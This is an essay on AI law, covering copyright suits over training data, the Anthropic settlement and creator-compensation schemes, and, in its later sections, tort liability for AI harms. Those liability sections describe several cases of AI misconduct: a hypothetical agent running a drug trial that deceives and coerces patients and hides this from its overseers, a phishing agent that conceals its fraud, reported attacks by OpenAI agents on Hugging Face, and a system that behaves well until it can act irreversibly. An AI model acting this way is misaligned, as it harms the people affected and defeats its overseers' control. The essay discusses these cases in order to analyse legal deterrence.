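The argument depends on the move from step 4 to step 5. In a typical piracy case, the illegal copy competes with the original. Here the developer makes the copies during training, and the competition comes later from books that would be legal if a person had written them.

Chhabria expected some authors to suffer more than others. He thought typical romance and spy novels could lose a lot of sales, as could lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, but Robert Caro's famous one probably would not. He was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

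Meta won anyway. The authors had mainly argued that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected the first claim because Llama could not produce any meaningful amount of their books. Even when trying to extract text, Meta's expert never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. He rejected the second as circular, because anyone who objects to a use can say that the user should have paid for it. The authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

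Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* reproduces the questions Chhabria wanted answered: whether the model can write such books or soon will, whether they compete with the plaintiffs' books, how many sales they take, and how much smaller the threat would be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books.

The hardest question for authors may be how much of their lost income was caused by unlicensed copying. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year and earns $2 on each. AI-written romances cut sales to 5,000, which costs the novelist $10,000 a year. If developers had trained only on licensed books and books whose copyright has expired, their models might have written slightly worse romances, and the novelist might have sold 5,500. Unlicensed copying then accounts for $1,000 of the loss, and the other $9,000 comes from competition that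 copyright would allow.

If models trained without the copied books could hardly write a romance, the novelist might have sold 9,000, and copying would account for $8,000. A developer that tells a court it can't do without copyrighted books therefore strengthens the authors' case on this point. Removing only one novelist's books from the training data would change almost nothing, but the fourth factor lets a judge consider what would happen if such copying were widespread.

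The US Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory a month before Chhabria did, in a May 2025 report that does not bind the courts. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the report concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not. On the fourth factor, the Office acknowledged it was in "uncharted territory" but thought the speed and scale of AI output posed a serious risk of diluting markets for similar works. It was least sympathetic to developers who use huge numbers of works commercially to make competing content, especially if they obtained the works illegally.

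Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, objects, among other things, that the dilution theory would also count against parody and criticism, which can reduce a work's sales. But Chhabria counted only harm from substitution, where buyers take something else *instead of* the original, and a harsh review that puts people off a novel does not replace it.

The group argues more convincingly that nobody knows how to separate the effect of one company's model on book sales from everything else that affects them. It also worries that judges would apply the rule beyond AI. If flooding a market with lawful works can make earlier copying illegal, a publisher might try the same argument against any new tool that makes people more productive.

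### What did the Third Circuit decide?

In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against an AI company on fair use, in a case about quite a different kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, many with questions based on Westlaw headnotes.

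In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit that ROSS's copying of Westlaw's material was not fair use. She called it "an ordinary copyright case". ROSS copied the material for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's, hoping to compete with it directly, and some law firms did switch to ROSS. ROSS's system found passages in existing judgments and did not write anything new.

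The ruling does not settle the dilution question, because nobody claimed that AI-written headnotes had flooded the market. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, and that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately.

Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), the trial judge in ROSS held that the effect on a *potential* market for AI training data was enough. Chhabria rejected that sort of claim four months later. If other courts follow the ROSS trial judge, authors could win without proving that they had lost readers to AI-written books.

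These disputes have now reached the combined lawsuits that news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Unions in the creative industries quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre fiction authors more worried about being replaced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replies that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep competing romances off the market if they do not infringe.

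The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief that companies already buy and sell licences for AI training, so the loss of that market is real harm. The US Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side on fair use. A September 2026 post on Masnick, Mullin and Moody's *fair use* page at the news site Techdirt agrees with the department's legal analysis but warns readers to be suspicious of the department's motives.

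No court has settled the question since the ROSS ruling. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described it as still open on 5 November, and the OpenAI case was still pending when Kang wrote on 20 November.

### Who got the Anthropic money?

Authors have won one very large sum, but it was for the pirating of their books, not for training. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use, but he did not excuse the millions of pirated books in the library it had built. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those books. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

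Fortune (2026) describes the payment as about $3,000 per book, for pirated copies that Anthropic used to train its Claude chatbot. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought the same books, scanned them and trained on them without paying the authors anything beyond the price of a copy. The Authors Guild notes that the company must also destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries, though it does not have to remove anything from Claude.

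The settlement list contains 482,460 books, according to Silicon Canals. Authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, by 16 April. The list has far fewer books than there were pirated files, partly because only books with a timely US copyright registration qualified.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v. Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports a final award of $101,561,111, plus nearly $3 million in expenses and a reserve of $18.2 million for handling the claims. That leaves about $1.38 billion for the claimants. If every claim is valid and the claimants share all of it, the payment would be roughly $3,130 per claimed book.

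An author may not keep all of that. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says the terms call for authors and publishers to split the payment equally, and it calls publishers the big winners. An author who shares the money this way gets a one-time payment of about $1,560 per book. For the romance novelist who is losing $10,000 a year, that replaces about eight weeks of lost income.

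The settlement also pays people who have lost no income. An author with ten listed books and steady sales would get about $15,600. That makes sense as compensation for ten pirated books, but not as help for people who are losing work.

Many of the people most exposed to AI own no copyright that would qualify, so even a settlement ten times as large would pay them nothing. Under US law, an employer normally owns what its staff write on the job. Freelancers who write brochures or website text often sign their rights over to the client, and few people register copyright in that kind of work anyway. Copy-editors work on other people's writing, and graduates who can't get a first job in publishing have not yet written anything a company could pirate.

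The ruling in the ROSS case likewise protects Thomson Reuters, which owns the headnotes. The company also used them to train its own AI search function. If it decided that AI could write the headnotes too, its copyright would not protect the editors' incomes.

### Is copyright the wrong instrument?

The lawyer Akshat Agrawal thinks that this mismatch is unavoidable. Agrawal, in *Copyright is the Wrong Answer*, argues that property rights attach to a "unit", such as a song, while AI takes away a role. People can own songs but can't own a career as a songwriter. A right over yesterday's songs does not guarantee anyone work tomorrow. (He represents an AI company, without pay, in an Indian copyright case.)

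He also points out that creators can sign away property such as copyright, and that most have already done so to get published. Stronger copyright would therefore mostly enrich publishers and record labels. By contrast, nobody can demand a creator's right to unemployment benefit in exchange for a book deal.

Tushnet reaches a similar conclusion, although she thinks most generative AI is bad for society. She expects that if AI companies had to buy licences, the money would go to big copyright owners. These owners might make one-time payments to their current authors, but future contracts would offer nothing extra for AI training, or as little as musicians get from Spotify. In her view, which she credits to Cory Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin, artists lack market power, not rights.

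This is a strong argument against simply giving creators more rights to sell, but lawmakers can also create a right that creators can't sign away. Under EU law, authors and performers keep a claim to fair payment when their films or recordings are rented out, even after transferring the rental right to a producer. A similar claim for AI training would address the worry about bad contracts, but it wouldn't help the brochure writer.

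Agrawal's history is less persuasive than his point about roles. He notes that some 350,000 women once worked as telephone operators in the United States, and that property rights did not help them when automatic exchanges eliminated nearly all of their jobs. But few people today argue that telephone companies had copied something the operators owned. Many authors do complain that their work has been copied, and that complaint is no weaker because other displaced workers did not have it.

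He instead wants income security, public funding for the arts and other support outside the market. Such income support need not depend on what a person has published.

### Copyright as labour policy

In *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (2025), the law professor Xiyin Tang argues that copyright is relevant to working conditions. According to Tang, intellectual property law has long divided power and money between creative workers and the firms that employ them, even though most theories of it consider only how many works people produce.

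Some of her examples come from copyright. The work-for-hire rule gives an employee's creations to the employer. The termination right, by contrast, lets authors take back rights they sold decades earlier, often after the work has proved far more valuable than expected. Firms also use intellectual property to make it harder for staff to move to a competitor when the law won't enforce non-compete agreements. In film and television, where unions are strong, studios hire so many writers partly because copyright makes scripts and films valuable to own.

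To protect the workers, Tang would therefore deny copyright to works made by AI. Her reason is unusual, since most people who oppose copyright in such works say human creation is special. Tang doubts this because so much modern creative work is done in large corporate teams.

Denying copyright to AI-generated work could protect creative workers' incomes quite well in some industries. Suppose a studio can save $100,000 by having AI write a film. If nobody owns the script, a rival can shoot the same story, and the studio may lose far more than it saved, so it has a reason to keep paying human writers. US law already requires a human author for copyright, so this incentive exists to some extent.

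Denying copyright to AI output would not help the freelancer who loses a $500 brochure job to a $20 chatbot, because the client doesn't care whether a competitor may legally copy the brochure. Even a studio could get around the rule by paying one writer, instead of the five it once paid, to rework an AI draft heavily enough to own much of the result. The incentive to hire people is strongest where exclusive ownership is worth a lot and human involvement is hard to fake.

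Tang does not want intellectual property law to replace employment or antitrust law, and her best example of protecting authors comes from antitrust. In *United States v. Bertelsmann* (2022), a court stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would have reduced competition for authors' books and so lowered authors' pay. She also warns against assuming that large copyright owners share their workers' interests. While individual creators sued AI companies and went on strike, the film studios' trade association told the Copyright Office in 2023 that AI could enhance human creativity. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have since taken legal action against AI companies for alleged infringement, but a studio that sues over its characters can still use AI to employ fewer people.

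Collective bargaining can restrict how studios use AI. The contract that Hollywood writers won after their 2023 strike stops studios from using AI-generated material to reduce a writer's credit or the rights that come with it, a protection that no claim against an AI developer would provide.

### Learning rights, licences and levies

Other proposals would make developers pay for training without waiting for courts to agree about fair use. Thomas Malone, who studies organisations at MIT, and the law professor Frank Pasquale have called for a new right over machine learning, or "learnright". Anyone training a model on a protected work would need the owner's permission, so authors would not have to prove market dilution or any other effect on their sales.

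Buying permission from millions of people is difficult. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books before it turned to pirate libraries. It found that individual authors, rather than publishers, usually held the rights for AI training, and that no organisation could license all those rights together. Only one publisher gave Meta a price. These obstacles don't excuse piracy, but a learning right would not remove them, and the largest developers could afford the negotiations most easily.

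A statutory licence avoids the negotiations because the law lets every developer use the works and sets a fee, or appoints someone to set it. In December 2025, a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a version of this. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. Developers that made money from their models would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass it on to creators. The department put the plan out for public comment.

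In December 2024 the UK government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works free of charge unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected fiercely, and in March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option. The US Copyright Office wanted to give voluntary licensing more time. Where that failed, it suggested considering extended collective licensing, which lets one organisation license a whole class of works, including those of non-members who haven't opted out.

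A percentage fee can raise a lot of money and still pay each person very little. Suppose AI companies earn $200 billion a year and pay 1% of that for training. If the central body divides the $2 billion equally among 20 million works, the romance novelist gets $100 a year for one book. A 10% fee would raise the payment to $1,000, which is still a tenth of the loss, and would be a substantial tax on AI.

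The central body could instead use the same $2 billion to replace half of the income that creative workers had lost, paying $5,000 a year to 400,000 people who had each lost $10,000. Austria offers some precedent for mixing the two purposes. It charged a levy on blank recording media to compensate artists for private copying and gave half of the proceeds to social and cultural institutions for artists' benefit. The EU's highest court accepted this arrangement in 2013, provided that the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to the money and did not discriminate.

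If payments to creative workers depend on lost income, it is hard to explain why a novelist should qualify and a call-centre worker should not. The novelist can say that AI developers used the novel, which is a good reason to pay for it, but that reason doesn't depend on how much income the novelist later lost.

### Payment for use or insurance for lost work?

The four-question test for stretching an existing law gives different results for these two purposes. Copyright is fairly well suited to paying people for the use of their works. It applies when a work is copied, it binds the developer who decides what to copy, and a licence fee or damages can compensate the owner. Courts also have long experience of deciding who copied what. The main uncertainty is whether fair use excuses the copying, which a legislature could settle either way.

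Copyright works less well when the aim is to protect incomes. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text can replace a creative worker without infringing copyright. Copyright also doesn't bind a client who stops ordering brochures or an employer who lays off a staff writer. When it does provide compensation, the amount depends on the works infringed rather than the income lost. The table compares the author's half of the Anthropic settlement payment with a hypothetical insurance scheme that replaces half of lost income.

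| Person | Income lost to AI each year | One-time payment from the settlement | Insurance payment each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist with ten listed books and steady sales | $0 | $15,600 | $0 |
| Novelist with one listed book | $10,000 | $1,560 | $5,000 |
| Freelance brochure writer | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Staff writer who took a lower-paid job | $15,000 | $0 | $7,500 |

Courts are also poorly placed to run anything like insurance. To find market dilution, a judge has to estimate how a whole genre would have sold if developers had trained on different books. The writers in *Bartz* sued in 2024, and Anthropic's final payment is not due until September 2027, which is too long a wait for someone who has just lost most of their commissions and has rent to pay.

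Self-employed writers are also hard to insure because a novelist's income rises and falls for many reasons. Support that depends only on low income may suit them better.

A government could try to close the gap by setting licence fees high enough to replace lost earnings. Kaplow and Shavell's argument against redistributing income through legal rules applies to such fees, because they would distort what developers train on. If a book adds $50 to the value of a model and the fee is $5,000, a developer that is free to choose will leave the book out. The novelist would then get no fee and still face nearly the same competition from AI.

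## Which AI harms can liability deter, and which are beyond it?

If an AI system causes harm that doesn't involve copying, such as an agent wrecking a company's servers or a chatbot's advice injuring a patient, the victim's best hope is usually tort law. A court that finds the developer liable normally awards compensatory damages, enough money to make up for the harm. The court values the harm after it happens, so nobody has to put a figure on the risk beforehand, as a tax office would.

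### Three kinds of liability

Negligence is the most general kind of liability. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts ask about care quite narrowly. When an SUV runs over a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company followed well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

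Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that frontier AI development should also count as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability covers companies that sell defective products. When the complaint is about a design or a missing warning, American courts usually ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better. That test is close to negligence, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. Plaintiffs tend to argue both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges a design defect and a failure to warn under each.

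The choice matters most when nobody was obviously careless. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and conceals what it did. In a negligence claim against the developer, the victims have to name a precaution that it failed to take and that would have prevented the fraud. In a product liability claim, they have to show a defect. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the agent committed the fraud. Weil uses this example to defend SB 358, a Rhode Island bill he helped to design, which takes a middle course. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

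### How the threat of paying makes developers careful

Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders, and the developer can reduce that chance by testing it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Basic | $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
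| Thorough | $4 million | 1% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Exhaustive | $8 million | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $8.5 million |

Thorough testing is best for society because it has the lowest total cost, counting both testing and harm. A developer that never pays for harm would skip testing. Under strict liability, the developer bears the total cost, so it chooses thorough testing without a regulator requiring it.

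A negligence rule gives the same result if courts require thorough testing, because the developer can spend $4 million and owe nothing. But if basic testing is the industry's usual practice and courts accept it as reasonable, the developer spends $2 million and leaves outsiders with $4 million of expected harm. The developer also has no reason to look for better tests than the usual ones.

Strict liability can also stop a release that isn't worth the risk. If the agent is worth $4.5 million to a careful developer, the developer will release it under negligence, which leaves them with costs of $4 million. Under strict liability their costs would be $5 million, so they won't release it, and society avoids a $500,000 loss.

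That reasoning leaves out benefits that the developer can't charge for. If the agent also did $1 million of good to people who never paid for it, perhaps by finding security holes in free software, the release would be worth making, but strict liability would block it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence partly for this reason. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. That is tidier in theory, but it requires a government that can identify the benefits and is willing to pay for them.

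### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, who later wrote with Kaplow about law and redistribution, asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when it is better to wait for harm and make someone pay, and when to set safety rules in advance. He gave four conditions:

1. **Knowledge.** Liability works better if the company knows more than a regulator about the risk and how to reduce it.
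2. **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
3. **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation works better if the company might escape a suit, for instance because each victim loses little or can't tell who was responsible.
4. **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts act only when there has been harm, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike.

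The scores below are rough judgements.

| | Income loss | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No clear advantage for developers | Developers know the model, police know the criminals | Developers know far more than regulators |
| Ability to pay | Uncertain | Enough for most fraud, not for a pandemic | Enough for most incidents, not for a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Very low | Often low | Fairly high if the agents leave traces |
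| Administrative cost of liability | Very high | High for many small losses | Low, because there are few frontier developers |

Income loss scores badly, and it hardly belongs in the table. Shavell compared ways to reduce harmful conduct, and a company that sells a cheaper service usually hasn't done anything harmful in his sense.

Liability is more likely to deter AI misuse when the crime is large. A bank that loses millions to one AI-assisted theft has the money and motive to investigate, but someone who loses $300 to a phishing email will probably never find out which model wrote it.

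Loss of control seems to be the harm best suited to liability, except that developers may be unable to pay for the damage. Their advantage in knowledge also has exceptions. For example, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and each of the accidents below has a 1% chance of happening. The developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment stops growing once the harm passes $50 billion.

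| Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Share of the harm it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |

A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk of the trillion-dollar accident would save society $5 billion but the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't take it. Weil similarly notes in an essay for Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

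How much this gap matters depends on how much of the total risk comes from catastrophes. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Someone who thinks such scenarios are far-fetched can rely much more on ordinary liability.

Negligence deters developers with limited assets better than strict liability does, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the precaution costs $0.4 billion instead of $1 billion. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only $0.25 billion, because the developer must pay for any accident that still happens. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it spends $0.4 billion to avoid an expected payment of $0.5 billion. This works only if a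 court would know about the precaution and require it. Even then, the developer would not take the $1 billion precaution, because it costs more than the expected payment.

### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes making a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because afterwards the company may no longer exist. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the plaintiff lost.

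*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the patients as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

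Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

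Weighting punitive damages by elasticity gives more of the money to patients whose injuries have a higher elasticity. Suppose 50 of the patients were hurt because the system deceived them (elasticity 1) and the other 50 because it made an ordinary mistake about doses (elasticity 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6. Each deceived patient gets about $33.3 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $6.7 million, which still adds up to $2 billion. The developer therefore gains much more from fixing the deception than from fixing the dosing mistakes.

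Without that weighting, the scheme could backfire. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that companies might try to eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe itself.

In the clinical trial example, the developer pays the right amount only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If there was only a 10% chance of that, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, not $10 million, and the formula gives each patient $200 million, or $20 billion in total. Weil suggests that finding CT is mostly a matter of adding up the harm the system actually did. That would keep the award at $2 billion and leave the developer with an expected bill of $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

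The larger award is the correct one, but like the damages from a catastrophe, it can exceed what the company can pay. The company with $50 billion in assets had an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion. If a near miss has a 10% chance of happening, the award has to be $100 billion, which would again bankrupt the company. It could pay in full only if near misses were at least 20% likely.

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly when warning shots are unlikely, though in 2024 he saw no strong reason to expect them to be. California alleges more than 80 episodes at OpenAI, which suggests he was right about the systems of 2026. The worrying case is an AI system capable enough to behave well until it can do something irreversible, because its developer might never face a lawsuit over a near miss.

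Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil proposes that outside evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each the probability that the system is capable of it and would do it. The sum of these probabilities is a lower bound, because the list will miss some ways. The jury has to use the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the company trained or deployed the system. Experts disagree widely about such numbers. If the jury put the risk at 0.0002% instead of 0.2%, each patient's punitive award would fall from $20 million to $20,000.

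In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that juries don't have to be precise, as long as they don't err systematically in one direction. He also argues that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it before the system has failed in a way that reveals the risk. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can apply one estimate to everyone, while under liability developers would have to guess what a future jury will believe.

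### What would have to change in the law?

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that existing American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applied. He would also drop the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Legislatures or state courts could make both changes.

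The size of the awards is a harder problem, because the Constitution limits punitive damages and an ordinary statute can't remove that limit. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil would charge the company for endangering millions of such people. He has some support in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where several justices took into account how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done.

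### What does insurance add?

A developer that thinks its system is safe will not worry much about a lawsuit, however large the damages. Weil therefore proposes that legislatures require liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. The insurer would form its own view of the risk and charge for it as soon as the system was in use. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough money to insure itself, couldn't deploy. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance of any harm.

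Liability insurance could restrain the over-optimistic developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, because their premiums would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own. The insurer also has to check how the developer behaves, because otherwise the insurance just spares a careless company from paying damages.

Insurance can't close the gap for the largest harms, though. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. At the $10 million that US agencies use for the value of one life, that pays for 1,000 deaths. Adding such a policy to the developer's $50 billion raises the money available to $60 billion, or 6% of a trillion-dollar harm. The insurer can't lose more than $10 billion either, so it has no financial reason to care whether the catastrophe costs $60 billion or $1 trillion.

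Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale documents that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance had not covered all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig reports the warning as saying that no single insurer may have the capacity. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), which cites a later version of the filing, goes further and says the whole industry together may not. Several insurers can share a risk that is too large for one, as they do for large aircraft fleets, but only a government could cover a risk too large for all of them together.

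### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, and worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that some developers would carelessly press ahead despite the risk of being held liable. They also suggested that strict liability might hold back innovation.

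Weil thinks liability should come first and other tools should fill the gaps. His main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so a regulator can only require known precautions, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to invent new ones. Because courts may be too slow, he wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance. He also proposes compulsory insurance to address the worry about reckless developers.

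The two sides also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of American nuclear operators and made them buy insurance up to the cap. The public bears the risk of any damage above it. Weil says his opponents saw the act as a possible model for AI. He objects that a cap does less harm in nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas AI safety has to depend largely on developers' fear of unlimited liability. But in practice a company can lose only what it owns, which is why his case depends so heavily on near-miss damages.

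In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan defends a stronger form of negligence liability. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person, the plaintiff could go to the jury without separate proof that the developer was careless. This rule would help the victims of the phishing agent. But he argues that liability on its own is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers.

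Weil's formula might make this worse. If a developer measures a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, future plaintiffs can use that measurement to set N. His rule also counts what a developer should have known, so wilful ignorance would not be a complete defence, but it would still be easier to defend than an alarming memo. Society depends on developers to find many of these dangers, so this seems like a good reason to require testing and disclosure by law.

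Weil has the stronger argument about accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay. For catastrophes, he relies on punitive damages that courts do not yet award and might strike down. Until courts award and uphold them, "gap-filler" fairly describes what tort law can do about catastrophes.

### Lost work, criminal users and missing plaintiffs

Tort law does not compensate people for losing customers to honest competition, so a freelance writer who loses work to a chatbot has no claim. Ramakrishnan would let more people sue over economic injury, but only where a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. A chatbot that told clients the writer was a plagiarist might qualify, but one that wrote good brochures cheaply would not.

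When a criminal misuses an AI model, the developer can argue that the crime broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the harm. American courts often reject that argument when the crime was the kind the defendant should have guarded against. The argument would therefore be weak for a developer that released a model without safeguards after its own tests showed that the model could help a novice obtain a pathogen. It would be strong if the model had only translated an email that turned out to be part of a fraud.

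Developers are less likely to be held liable when the causal chain between their decision and the harm is longer. Weil thinks that if Meta released an open model and terrorists modified it to build a bioweapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But if the release instead helped Chinese labs catch up, and this pushed OpenAI to hurry and release something harmful, no court would hold Meta liable, even if its decision contributed to the harm.

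Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. Disinformation that makes an election less fair injures everyone slightly, and Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that it would support a legal claim. He also concedes that liability does little to control governments, which are often immune from suit, or foreign developers with no assets in the victim's country. Liability also won't lead companies to fund enough safety research, since other companies can use the results for free.

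### The states as plaintiffs

A state can sometimes sue when no individual can. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit filed in June that combines claims of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violation of a consumer protection statute. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability would partly address the limited-assets problem, because an executive who could lose a personal fortune has a reason to worry about harms that would bankrupt the company. In October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). According to Boone, those suits are mainly about harm to children and dangerous advice from chatbots.

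California's November suit is the first of these to centre on loss of control. The state is suing for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim requires it to prove what Hugging Face lost. To support the nuisance claim, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models, and broke its own internal policies. This closely resembles a negligence claim, except that the public takes the place of the injured person.

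The state's unfair competition claim relies heavily on OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. This gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less about safety, since a company that promised nothing would be harder to sue for misleading people.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state seeks fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled Californians, they would total $2.5 billion. The state's other demands, that OpenAI be ordered to change its practices and that it give up profits, could therefore matter more than the fines.

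Four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same California law, the Unfair Competition Law. They want an injunction, and quote the developers' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". This suit at least covers OpenAI's rivals. But private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property themselves, and the risk of a future catastrophe has not yet caused anyone such a loss.

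### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be right.

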